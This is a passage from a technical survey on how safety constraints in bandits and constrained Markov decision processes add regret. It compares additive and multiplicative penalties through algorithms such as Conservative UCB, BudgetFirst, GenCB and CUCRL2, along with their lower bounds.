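# The Regret Cost of Safety Constraints in Constrained Markov Decision Processes: Additive and Multiplicative Penalties

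## Regret, baselines and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from the rewards its actions bring. The agent starts without knowing which actions bring high rewards, so it has to try some that turn out badly. Regret is the total expected reward it loses over the whole run compared with always following the best allowed policy. Some bad tries are unacceptable. A company cannot give up most of its revenue while it tests new web pages, and a car cannot drift across the middle of the road while it learns to steer. Researchers write such requirements as constraints that must hold during learning, usually in a constrained Markov decision process. A constraint limits what the agent may try, which slows learning and adds to the regret by an amount that depends on the kind of constraint.

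### Bandits and regret

The simplest model of learning by trial and error is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look the same but pay differently. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of A actions, or arms, and sees a reward between 0 and 1 drawn from that arm's fixed, unknown distribution. It does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the examples of a news site picking a headline for each visitor and a doctor picking a treatment for each patient.

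Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, μ⋆ for the largest of these means, and aₜ for the arm the agent pulls in round t. The regret is then

R(T) = T μ⋆ − [μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)].

An agent that never learns loses the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. An agent that tries every arm a set number of times and then commits to the best-looking one can reduce this to about T^(2/3). Algorithms that adjust their exploration based on observed rewards achieve √(AT), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than √(AT) in the worst case.

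A short calculation explains the square root. Suppose two arms differ in mean reward by ε. The average of n noisy rewards is typically off by about 1/√n, so the agent needs about 1/ε² pulls to tell which arm is better. Until then it pulls the worse arm a sizable fraction of the time and loses ε with each such pull, for a total loss of roughly ε × 1/ε² = 1/ε. This loss grows as the gap shrinks, but when 1/ε² exceeds T, the agent never finds out which arm is better and loses at most εT. The two expressions both equal √T when ε = 1/√T. With A arms, the agent has to pull each one about 1/ε² times, and the same reasoning gives √(AT).

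This describes the hardest case for a given T. On a problem whose gaps are large and fixed, regret can grow as slowly as log T.

### Confidence bounds, optimism and pessimism

To choose its next action, the agent needs a bound on how far its average rewards might be from the true means. Slivkins uses a confidence radius of √(2 log T / n) for an arm that has been pulled n times. Adding the radius to the arm's average reward gives the upper confidence bound, and subtracting it gives the lower one. With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every true mean lies between its two bounds in all T rounds.

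An optimistic agent pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, a rule known as the UCB algorithm. An arm can have a high upper bound because its mean reward is high, in which case pulling it is right, or because the agent has little data on it, in which case the pull is informative. As long as the bounds hold, each pull after the first few loses at most twice the pulled arm's confidence radius. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the algorithm's regret as √(AT) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

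Pessimism means using the lower bound to certify that an arm is safe. For example, an agent might have T = 10,000 rounds and three arms. One arm is a baseline that has been in use for years and has a known mean of 0.50. The other two are new.

| Arm | Pulls so far | Average reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (mean known) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X | 1,842 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
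| Y | 460 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An optimistic agent pulls Y because its upper bound, 0.75, is the highest. If a safety rule forbids any pull with an expected reward below 0.45, which is 90% of the baseline's, the agent can still pull X, whose lower bound is 0.50. Y's average is 0.55, but its lower bound is 0.35, so the agent cannot be confident that Y is safe. If the average stays at 0.55, Y's lower bound will reach 0.45 only after 1,842 pulls. That is almost 1,400 more than Y has had so far, and the rule does not yet allow the agent to make them. Every safe learning algorithm needs a way around this problem.

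### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit, an action earns a reward and also moves the agent to a new situation, or state, which affects what it can earn afterwards. The episodic version has S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. For a robot that repeatedly walks from a start line to a finish line, each walk is an episode. At step h, the agent in state s takes action a, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on h, s and a. The agent has to estimate these probabilities from experience.

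A policy π is a rule that gives, for every state and step, a probability for each action. Its value V(π) is the expected total reward it earns in one episode, a number between 0 and H. With V⋆ for the value of the best policy and πₜ for the policy the agent uses in episode t, the regret is

R(T) = [V⋆ − V(π₁)] + … + [V⋆ − V(π_T)].

A bandit is a Markov decision process with one state and one step, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*.

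The worst-case rate for these processes is √(H³SAT). Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that, under mild conditions on S, A and H and for T ≥ HSA, every algorithm has regret of at least √(H³SAT)/(48√6) on some process. Their hard cases behave like a bandit with about HSA arms, where up to about H units of reward depend on finding the right arm. Replacing A with HSA in the bandit rate √(AT) and multiplying by H gives √(H³SAT). When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

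Algorithms have matched this rate up to logarithmic factors since 2017. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) removed those factors for large T in *Closing the Log Gap*. To do this, their algorithm gives up strict optimism. The bonus it adds for uncertainty shrinks faster as visits accumulate, and its estimates may sometimes fall below the true values.

O(·) denotes an upper bound and Ω(·) a lower bound, each up to a constant factor, and Õ(·) is an upper bound that also hides logarithmic factors. These constants can make a large difference. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and 10,000 episodes, √(H³SAT) is about 56,600, but the loss that Domingues and colleagues prove unavoidable is about 480, out of at most 200,000 units of reward in the whole run. The rate therefore describes how regret scales but doesn't reliably predict how much reward a particular agent will lose.

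### Constraints on reward and constraints on cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity to each step, a cost between 0 and 1. C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π in one episode. The task is to maximize V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ, where τ is a given threshold. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a vehicle that should arrive as soon as possible without crossing the middle of the road. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses the example of a plant whose temperature should stay below a maximum.

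V⋆ now stands for the value of the best policy that respects the limit. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than V⋆, so low regret means little unless the violations are also small.

Such a requirement is a cost constraint, because it limits something separate from the reward. A conservative constraint sets a minimum on the reward itself. The agent must earn at least V₀ − κ per episode, where V₀ is the value of a baseline policy π₀ and κ is the tolerated shortfall. If the agent may lose a fraction α of the baseline's value, then κ = αV₀; in the three-arm example, α is 0.1 and κ is 0.05. The baseline gap Δ₀ = V⋆ − V₀ is how much the agent can gain by learning. A conservative constraint never rules out the best policy, which by definition earns at least as much as the baseline, but a cost constraint often rules out the policy with the highest reward.

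Formally, though, the conservative constraint is a special case of the cost constraint, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*. If the cost at every step is 1 minus the reward, then C(π) = H − V(π), and the requirement V(π) ≥ V₀ − κ becomes C(π) ≤ H − V₀ + κ.

Cost constraints also need a baseline if they are to hold from the first episode. At that point the agent has no data, so its upper bound on the cost of any untried policy is H, and it can certify only a policy that someone has supplied. (Pessimism uses the upper bound for costs because high costs are bad.) *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) distinguishes two distances that then matter. The initial margin d is the distance from the baseline's cost up to the threshold, based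 on the agent's cost bound for that baseline. The Slater margin ρ is the largest such distance that any policy can achieve. If the threshold is 10, the baseline costs 9 and the lowest-cost policy costs 4, then d = 1 and ρ = 6. The agent knows d at the start, but not ρ.

Either kind of constraint can be cumulative or per-episode, which gives four cases. A cumulative constraint applies to the running total over all episodes so far, so good episodes can offset bad ones. A per-episode constraint applies to the policy in each episode.

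| | Cumulative | Per-episode |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | V(π₁) + … + V(πₜ) ≥ t(V₀ − κ) for every t. A company tests new web pages, and its revenue to date must stay within 10% of what the old page would have brought in. | V(πₜ) ≥ V₀ − κ for every t. A robot tries new gaits, and on each walk it must expect to do nearly as well as with its old gait. |
| Cost | C(π₁) + … + C(πₜ) ≤ tτ for every t. A factory tries new settings under an emissions allowance that grows by the same amount each day, so clean days make up for dirty ones. | C(πₜ) ≤ τ for every t. A self-driving car learns a route, and on each trip its expected number of line crossings must stay below a limit. |

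The web company example comes from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the cumulative conservative constraint for bandits. The robot example comes from Li and colleagues, who prefer the per-episode form because a robot can damage itself on one walk even if its average over many walks is good. Any policy sequence that satisfies the per-episode constraint also satisfies the cumulative one, but the converse does not hold.

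In the three-arm example, the time scale of the constraint determines whether the agent can build up a surplus before exploring. Under a cumulative constraint, each pull of the baseline earns 0.05 more than the required 0.45. Two pulls build a surplus of 0.10, enough to offset the shortfall from one pull of Y even if Y's true mean is as low as 0.35. Under a per-episode constraint, the agent cannot carry a surplus forward, but it can still play Y with probability 1/3 and the baseline otherwise. This keeps the expected reward in that round at or above 0.45, provided Y's mean is at least 0.35.

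The randomising agent, like all four cases in the table, is safe only in expectation. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a cost limit of 25 per episode and a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The policy satisfies the constraint because its mean cost is 10, even though one episode in ten incurs four times the limit. In the classification of *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the strictest constraints must hold at every time step, while the most common ones limit an "expected cumulative" cost. That cost is summed over the steps of one episode, so the constraint belongs in the right-hand column above.

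The agent relies on confidence bounds that can fail, so the usual guarantee is that the constraint holds in all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ chosen in advance.

### Additive and multiplicative penalties

A constraint can raise regret above the unconstrained rate in two ways. An additive penalty is an extra term P that does not grow with T, apart from logarithms:

R(T) = Õ(√(H³SAT) + P).

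A multiplicative penalty is a factor M on the term that grows with T:

R(T) = Õ(M × √(H³SAT)).

In papers on cost constraints, the factor is typically 1/d or 1/ρ. Since ρ can be as large as H, 1/ρ may be smaller than 1. Zuo and Stradi therefore also express the margin as a share of the largest possible cost, ρ/H, whose inverse is never below 1.

The two penalties can look the same over a short run. Suppose unconstrained learning loses 1,000 units of reward over 10,000 episodes, and hence about 10,000 units over a million. An additive penalty of 5,000 brings these totals to 6,000 and 15,000. A multiplicative penalty of 6 brings them to 6,000 and 60,000. As the run gets longer, the additive penalty becomes a negligible part of the total, while the multiplicative penalty keeps regret six times as high as in unconstrained learning.

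Wu and colleagues used this pair of terms to compare two algorithms for the same bandit problem. Li and colleagues used it to compare two kinds of constraint. Their conservative constraint adds a term to the regret, whereas the regret of earlier algorithms for general cost constraints has a coefficient in front of √T. Such a large difference is odd because the conservative constraint is formally a special case of a cost constraint. Either the algorithms for cost constraints are inefficient and a better one would remove the coefficient, or something about a separate cost makes learning inherently harder.

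### Notation

The literature has no common notation, and several letters change meaning between papers. The second column of the table gives the symbols defined above.

| Quantity | Symbol | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zuo and Stradi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes (rounds in a bandit) | T | n | T | K | K | T |
| Steps per episode | H | – | H | H | H | L |
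| Tolerated shortfall | κ | αμ₀ | αμ₀ | κ | – | – |
| Cost threshold | τ | – | – | – | τ | α |
| Initial margin | d | – | – | – | τ − c⁰ | d |
| Slater margin | ρ | – | – | – | – | ρ |

The symbols K and κ are easy to misread. Wu and colleagues use K for the number of arms excluding the default, so they have K + 1 arms in total. When Li and colleagues compare their regret with that of other algorithms, κ is the tolerated shortfall in some rows and the safety margin in others. Some papers write the Slater margin as ζ. Zuo and Stradi minimise losses instead of maximising rewards, and they let the losses change arbitrarily between episodes.

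T sometimes counts single steps rather than episodes. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this convention and gives the unconstrained lower bound as √(H²SAT). T episodes contain HT steps, so replacing T with HT gives √(H³SAT) again.

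## The exploration budget in multi-armed bandits

Wu and colleagues contrasted additive and multiplicative penalties by comparing two algorithms for a company that tests new web pages and may lose at most 10% of its revenue to date. The company could stay within this limit by testing the new pages on a tenth of its traffic. But if the best pages differ only slightly, this test takes a very long time to find the winner, and stopping it early forfeits the possible gain.

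In the bandit version, the current page is the default arm, with mean reward μ₀, and there are K new arms. After every round, the mean rewards of the arms played so far must average at least μ₀ − κ, where κ = αμ₀. The budget is what the agent has earned beyond this minimum:

Zₜ = μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) − (μ₀ − κ)t.

The constraint holds as long as the budget never becomes negative. Each play of the default arm adds κ to the budget, and each pull of a new arm i changes it by μᵢ − (μ₀ − κ). If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the default arm adds 0.05 per play, an arm with mean 0.6 adds 0.15, an arm with mean 0.4 removes 0.05, and an arm with mean 0 removes 0.45. Nine plays of the default arm therefore offset one pull of an arm with mean 0.

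The agent does not know the means of the new arms, so it cannot compute its budget exactly. It has to decide how much to save before it explores.

### Saving the whole budget first

The obvious approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to save enough at the start to cover everything that could go wrong later. It relies on a guarantee for ordinary UCB, whose regret over the whole run is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

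R_worst = O(√(KT log(log T / δ))).

The best arm is at least as good as the default arm, so an agent with regret of at most R_worst has earned at least μ₀t − R_worst after t rounds. This meets the required minimum of (μ₀ − κ)t once κt ≥ R_worst. BudgetFirst therefore plays the default arm for the first R_worst/κ rounds, then runs UCB without further checks.

Each round of saving adds Δ₀ to the regret, so the saving phase adds Δ₀R_worst/κ in total. If Δ₀ is fixed, say at 0.2, this added regret is proportional to √T/κ, and the penalty is multiplicative, with a factor of order 1/κ.

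For example, take four new arms and κ = 0.05, and ignore constants and logarithms. Over 10,000 rounds, R_worst is about 200, so BudgetFirst builds up its budget for 4,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, R_worst is about 2,000, so it does this for 40,000 rounds. The new arms are no more dangerous over a million rounds, but BudgetFirst takes longer because it builds up enough budget in advance to cover losses spread over the whole run, and ignores the reward that good arms will bring in by then.

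### Conservative UCB

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose instead, Conservative UCB, explores as soon as it can afford the next pull and returns to the default arm when it cannot. In each round it takes four steps:

1. For each new arm i, which it has pulled Nᵢ times so far, it computes an upper and a lower confidence bound with radius √(ψ/Nᵢ). If the lower bound λᵢ is negative, it uses 0 instead, because no mean is below 0. Both bounds for the default arm equal μ₀.
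2. It finds the arm J with the highest upper bound, which is the arm that ordinary UCB would play.
3. It computes a pessimistic estimate of the budget after a pull of J: ξ = N₀μ₀ + N₁λ₁ + … + N_Kλ_K + λ_J − (μ₀ − κ)t.
4. If ξ ≥ 0, it plays J. Otherwise it plays the default arm.

The quantity ψ sets the width of the bounds. A simple choice is ψ = 2 log(KNᵢ³/δ), which makes every bound hold in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Wu and colleagues also give a longer formula that produces narrower bounds in practice.

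In step 3, the algorithm values all past pulls of an arm at the arm's current lower bound, so the estimated budget rises as new data raises that bound.

At the start, however, every new arm has a lower bound of 0, so the agent spends most early rounds on the default arm. With α = 0.1, it plays the default arm nine times and makes its first exploratory pull in round 10. It then needs nine more default plays for each further pull until some arm's lower bound rises above 0. With four new arms, δ = 1/10,000 and the narrower bounds, the lower bound of an arm that averages 0.6 rises above 0 only after 48 pulls of that arm.

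### Why the penalty is additive

The proof assumes that all the confidence bounds hold, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The constraint is then satisfied because the agent plays a new arm only when even the pessimistic budget would stay at or above 0, and playing the default arm can only increase the true budget.

The regret has two parts, one from the new arms and one from the default arm. Let L be the value of ψ after T pulls. Each time the agent pulls a new arm i, it loses at most twice the arm's confidence radius, so the gap Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ is at most 2√(L/Nᵢ). The agent therefore pulls arm i at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times and loses at most 4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ on it. Ordinary UCB has the same bound. Playing the default arm delays exploration but does not increase the amount needed.

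To count the plays of the default arm, consider the last round in which the agent makes one. In that round ξ was negative, or the agent would have played a new arm. Rearranging ξ < 0, with all counts taken just before that round, gives

κN₀ < (μ₀ − κ) + N₁(μ₀ − κ − λ₁) + … + N_K(μ₀ − κ − λ_K).

The left side is everything the default arm has paid into the budget. On the right, each new arm has one term, which is the amount it has drained from the budget according to the pessimistic estimate. An arm's lower bound is at most two radii below its true mean, so arm i has drained at most

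Sᵢ = Nᵢ(μ₀ − κ − μᵢ) + 2√(LNᵢ).

If the arm's mean is below the required minimum μ₀ − κ, both terms are positive, but the agent stops pulling the arm after at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 pulls. The drain is therefore at most 8L/Δᵢ + 2.

If the arm's mean is above the minimum, the agent may pull it any number of times. Each pull adds to the true budget, so the first term is negative and its magnitude grows in proportion to Nᵢ, while the allowance for uncertainty grows only with √Nᵢ. The drain therefore peaks and then falls, never exceeding L/(μᵢ − μ₀ + κ), or L/(Δ₀ + κ) for the best arm.

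Suppose the best arm has a mean and an observed average reward of 0.6, and ψ is about 18. After 200 pulls, its lower bound is 0.30, and it has reduced the estimated budget by 200 × 0.15 = 30 units. After 800 pulls, its lower bound is 0.45 and the total reduction is back to 0. Further pulls add to the estimated budget, which the agent can use to explore the other arms. The penalty does not grow with √T because the agent needs default plays only to cover a temporary shortfall, whose size does not depend on the length of the run.

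Adding up the drains, dividing by κ and multiplying by the loss Δ₀ per default play gives the bound that Wu and colleagues state:

R(T) ≤ Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/κ + (6L/κ) Σ Δ₀/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}.

The first sum runs over the new arms that are worse than the best one, and the second over all new arms. (The published proof allows one radius between an arm's lower bound and its true mean where the definitions allow two. Correcting this changes the 6 to an 8.)

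The larger of Δᵢ and Δ₀ − Δᵢ is at least Δ₀/2, so no ratio in the second sum exceeds 2. In the worst case over all gaps, the regret is therefore

R(T) = O(√(TKL) + KL/κ).

The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and KL/κ is the additive penalty. It depends on T only through L.

Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty is much smaller when the default arm is nearly optimal and most other arms are clearly bad. The bad arms do contribute little, because their ratios Δ₀/Δᵢ are small. But the sum also includes the best arm, for which Δᵢ = 0 and the ratio is 1, so the stated penalty is always at least 6L/κ unless the default arm is optimal. Applying the limit of L/(Δ₀ + κ) on the best arm's drain gives a tighter bound, in which the best arm contributes LΔ₀/(κ(Δ₀ + κ)). This contribution shrinks to 0 as the default arm approaches the optimum. Yang and colleagues later proved a lower bound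 with the same dependence on Δ₀.

With probability 1 − δ, the guarantee holds in every round. If the constraint only has to hold in expectation, the agent can set δ = 1/T and replace α with the slightly stricter α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ). Even if the agent earned nothing whenever the bounds failed, its expected total reward would be at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′)μ₀t = (1 − α)μ₀t. The regret stays of the same order as long as α is somewhat larger than 1/T.

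### The penalty is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of order K/κ. Suppose that an algorithm's expected total reward after T rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀T, whatever the means of the new arms, and that rewards have normal noise with variance 1. Then for some choice of means its expected regret is at least

max{K/((16e + 8)κ), √(KT)/√(16e + 8)},

where 16e + 8 is about 51.5. The result requires both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ to be at least √(K/T) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + 1/2). This condition keeps all the means in the proof between 0 and 1.

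K/κ comes from comparing K + 1 cases. In the first, every new arm is worse than the default arm by ε = K/(4κT), so the default is best and the constraint limits the agent's total loss to κT. In each of the other K cases, a different new arm is better than the default by ε. To do well in all of these cases, the agent has to test every new arm, which takes at least 1/(4ε²) pulls of each. In the first case, these pulls lose K × ε × 1/(4ε²) = K/(4ε) = κT, the entire allowance. The proof makes the inequality strict, so the agent cannot finish all the tests without breaking the constraint. In at least one of the other cases, it therefore misses the better arm for a large part of the run and loses on the order of εT = K/(4κ). The T cancels because a longer run lets the agent detect smaller improvements, but also means that it loses reward over more rounds when it misses them.

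The upper bound is a sum and the lower bound is a maximum, but a sum of two terms is at most twice the larger one, so the bounds agree up to constants and the factor L. Conservative UCB is therefore nearly optimal in the worst case. The lower bound relies on the constraint only in round T, so dropping the constraint in all earlier rounds would not improve the worst-case rate.

The K/κ penalty term determines the lower bound only when κ is very small, below about 0.0028 for K = 4 and T = 10,000. At κ = 0.05, the penalty term is 1.6 and the learning term is 28, so the unavoidable regret from the constraint is small compared with that from learning.

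### When the default arm's mean is unknown

A company may not know exactly what its current page earns, so Wu and colleagues give the default arm confidence bounds too. The terms in the estimated budget that involve the default arm's mean add up to (N₀ − (1 − α)t)μ₀. While N₀ is below (1 − α)t, this sum is negative and a higher μ₀ makes the constraint harder to meet, so the pessimistic choice is the default arm's upper bound. If N₀ is at least (1 − α)t, the default plays alone satisfy the constraint.

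When the baseline's reward is unknown, the regret bound barely changes, with a 7 in place of the 6. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) also finds that the rate stays the same for linear bandits, in which each arm has known features and its mean reward is a linear function of them.

### Experiments

For the simulations, Wu and colleagues used a default arm with mean 0.5, one better arm with mean 0.6 and three worse arms with mean 0.4. They first fixed T at 10,000 and varied α from 0 to 1, then fixed α at 0.1 and varied T. Each data point averages about 4,000 runs.

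The theoretical bound is too loose to predict the outcome at this scale. With α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the stated bound is about 6,500, but an agent that always played the default arm would lose only 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000.

The regret of Conservative UCB rose above that of ordinary UCB as α approached 0. With α fixed at 0.1, its average regret came close to that of UCB in long runs, as expected from an additive penalty. Learning the default arm's mean during the run made relatively little difference. Some of that difference was unrelated to safety, because the version that knew the mean also did better at α = 1, where the constraint has no effect. BudgetFirst had to build up a large budget before it could explore.

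Wu and colleagues also tested Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm from Lattimore's *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015) that trades higher overall regret for a small loss relative to one chosen arm. It performed very well, but it satisfies the constraint only in the last round and explores freely before that. Requiring safety in every round can therefore increase regret considerably in practice, even though it does not change the worst-case rate. All these runs used the same five arm means, so they provide little evidence of how the algorithms would compare with many arms or a poor default.

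Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that most of the loss comes from the agent's uncertainty about its budget. When they gave Conservative UCB the exact budget, which no real agent could know, its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB. They then tested two changes that a real agent could use, on problems with ten arms, a million rounds and α = 0.05, with the fourth-best arm as the default. A tighter estimate of the budget reduced regret by 43%, a different rule for unsafe rounds reduced it by 12%, and both changes together reduced it by more than 51%. Under the new rule, if the arm with the highest upper bound is too risky, the agent plays the most promising arm that its budget allows, and plays the default arm only if there is none. These figures come from the problem, out of 70, on which the new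 algorithm had the smallest advantage.

Wu and colleagues had suggested instead playing the arm with the highest lower bound in unsafe rounds. They argued that this could improve regret by at most a constant factor. In tests by Garcelon and colleagues, it was much less effective than choosing the most promising arm that the budget allowed. An arm with a high lower bound builds up the budget quickly, but the agent already knows a lot about it and learns little from another pull.

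Garcelon and colleagues also studied a manager who checks the total only at fixed intervals. Between checks, the agent can fall below the required total as long as the surplus from playing the default arm until the next check would make up the shortfall. If the interval is long enough, the penalty disappears from their regret bound. This is consistent with the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, because √(KT) is larger than K/κ in runs that long.

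### Adversarial and realised rewards

The results so far assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Wu and colleagues also consider adversarial bandits, in which an opponent who knows the agent's strategy can choose any rewards between 0 and 1 for the new arms. The agent protects itself by choosing arms at random. The default arm always gives a reward of μ₀, and the constraint applies to the rewards the agent actually receives.

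The agent can compute its budget by adding up these rewards, so it doesn't need confidence bounds. It follows an ordinary adversarial algorithm whenever the constraint would still hold if the next reward were 0, and plays the default arm otherwise. This rule satisfies the constraint with certainty.

The regret bound again comes from the last round τ in which the agent plays the default. In that round, the agent's total reward is below (μ₀ − κ)τ. Ignoring logarithms, the regret of the ordinary algorithm is at most about √(Kτ), so the total must also be at least about μ₀τ − √(Kτ). Both bounds can hold only if κτ is at most about √(Kτ), so τ is at most about K/κ². All default plays happen by then, and each can lose up to 1. The penalty is therefore of order K/κ², up to logarithms, instead of K/κ. At κ = 0.05 it is 20 times as large. Wu and colleagues left open whether the larger penalty comes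 from the algorithm, the analysis or the problem itself.

Later work suggests that the safety test is not the cause. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, applied the same test to arms with fixed reward distributions. Their algorithm, GenCB, turns any standard bandit algorithm into a conservative one. If the standard algorithm has expected regret of at most B(T), GenCB has expected regret of at most B(T) + CΔ₀, where C does not depend on T at all. With UCB as the standard algorithm, the bound is

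O(G log T + [GΔ₀/(κ(Δ₀ + κ))] × log²[G/(κ(Δ₀ + κ))]),

where G is the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the arms that are worse than the best one. Since Δ₀/(Δ₀ + κ) is less than 1, the penalty contains only one factor of 1/κ, apart from logarithms.

The proof also uses the last default play. After m pulls of the new arms, the rewards received from them exceed the required minimum by about (Δ₀ + κ)m, minus UCB's regret and random fluctuations of about √m. The surplus grows faster than either deduction, so the shortfall has a maximum that does not depend on T. The factor G becomes large when two arms are nearly tied because the argument uses UCB's gap-dependent regret. If the same argument uses UCB's worst-case regret of about √(Km) instead, the penalty becomes KΔ₀/(κ(Δ₀ + κ)) up to logarithms, which is at most K/κ.

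GenCB gives a stronger guarantee than Conservative UCB because it keeps the company's actual revenue above the minimum in every run, not just its expected revenue in most runs. This is possible only because Du and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative and that the default arm's reward is either a known constant or random within a known positive range. Wu and colleagues allow noise that can make a reward negative, so no algorithm could guarantee a minimum with certainty in their setting.

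GenCB also had lower regret in simulations. Du and colleagues tested it with 24, 72 and 144 new arms, with mean rewards evenly spaced from 0.8 to 0.2, and a default arm with a reward of 0.7. Its extra regret over ordinary UCB stayed constant as T increased, and it played the default arm less often than Conservative UCB. GenCB counts every reward as soon as it arrives, whereas Conservative UCB credits a new arm only after the arm's lower bound rises above 0.

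Adversarial rewards alone do not seem to force a penalty of K/κ² rather than K/κ either. Lattimore modified a standard adversarial algorithm so that it starts with extra weight on one arm. For a known T and any chosen B, its expected regret is at most B relative to that arm and at most about B/2 + 2KT/B relative to any other arm, up to a logarithm. When the allowance κT is below √(KT), the constraint is tight, and setting B = κT satisfies it in round T with a penalty of about K/κ. If K/κ² is unavoidable, it must be because the constraint applies in every round, or because it applies to actual rather than expected rewards.

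The combination could plausibly be harder. With fixed distributions, the agent may also need about K/κ² default plays, but only when Δ₀ is small, and then each play loses little. When Δ₀ is large, the best arm refills the budget quickly and the agent needs fewer default plays. An adversary could force many default plays even when each one loses a lot, by giving the new arms high rewards mainly while the agent is playing the default arm.

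Other researchers have required the total loss relative to the baseline to stay constant however long the run, which is stricter than tolerating a shortfall of κ per round. Lattimore proved that if the baseline is a single default arm, this requirement makes the worst-case regret relative to every other arm grow in proportion to T. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth for baselines that choose at random and play every action with at least some probability p, because each play of such a baseline also provides information about the alternatives.

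The algorithm of Müller and colleagues mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm that starts with very little weight. When the baseline's estimated losses are well above those of the best fixed action, the algorithm doubles the learner's weight and restarts it. By then the learner has gained enough over the baseline to cover what it might lose at the higher weight. The expected loss relative to the baseline is at most 1 over the whole run, and the regret is at most about √T/p. Müller and colleagues also prove that regret of order √(T/p) is unavoidable for large T. A baseline that rarely tries some actions has a small p and therefore multiplies the regret, even though the constraint is on reward.

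*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) removes the need to know T in advance. In its setting, each action combines several items, such as the products on a recommendation page, and the baseline only has to use every item with some probability. The expected loss relative to the baseline then grows at most as log T, and regret against an adversary grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the baseline leaves some items out, an algorithm that limits this loss as tightly can have regret of order T/log T. The baseline of Wu and colleagues plays only the default arm, so neither result settles whether K/κ² is necessary.

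## The exact price of a cumulative budget in Markov decision processes

The default arm of a bandit gives the same reward regardless of the agent's past actions, so the agent can rebuild its budget at any time. In a Markov decision process, exploration can leave the agent in a bad state, where even the baseline earns less than usual. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues gave the first analysis of this harder problem in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They showed that a budget still works, but their penalty for episodic processes is larger than necessary. Yang and colleagues then calculated how much budget the agent needs to explore and derived upper and lower bounds of the same form.

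### When the process never restarts

Garcelon and colleagues start with an agent that acts for T consecutive steps, without episodes. They measure a policy by its gain g, the long-run average reward per step. Suppose a shop manager tries a new ordering policy and the stock runs out. When the manager returns to the usual policy, the baseline, the shop has little to sell at first, so it earns less than if the manager had never experimented. These first steps back on the baseline may add nothing to the budget.

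Garcelon and colleagues take the sequence of policies that the agent has used, treat it as if it were fixed in advance, and require its expected total reward to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. A constraint on gains alone would ignore what happens before a policy settles into its long-run behaviour. The agent could not guarantee a constraint on the rewards it actually receives, because even the optimal policy can have a run of bad luck. It also could not check a constraint on its expected reward averaged over all the ways its learning might have gone, since it sees only one of them.

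The CUCRL2 algorithm works in phases and follows one policy in each. At the start of a phase, it computes an optimistic policy and a pessimistic estimate of that policy's gain g, the long-run average reward per step. It uses the policy only if the constraint would still hold at the end of the phase, and otherwise runs the baseline. Depending on the starting state, a policy's expected reward over t steps can differ from gt by up to an amount called the span. The algorithm deducts one span per phase to allow for this difference.

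The number of phases can grow as √T, and the bound on the time spent on the baseline is of order √T/κ, where κ is α times the baseline's gain. Each step on the baseline loses reward, so the bound amounts to a multiplicative penalty, whereas the same constraint has only an additive penalty in bandits.

This growth seems to be an artifact of the proof. Garcelon and colleagues count the phases in the whole run, but only those before the last baseline phase can affect the decision to play it. If that phase starts after X steps, there have been at most about √(SAX) phases, and the estimation errors so far also sum to order √X. The inequality in the proof then becomes κX ≤ c√X, where c depends on T only through logarithms, so X ≤ c²/κ². Up to logarithms, the time spent on the baseline therefore does not grow with T, and the penalty is additive here too.

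The constant c can still be very large. It includes the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another, because the agent has to allow for the worst case when it evaluates an untried policy. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a conservative agent can avoid this dependence.

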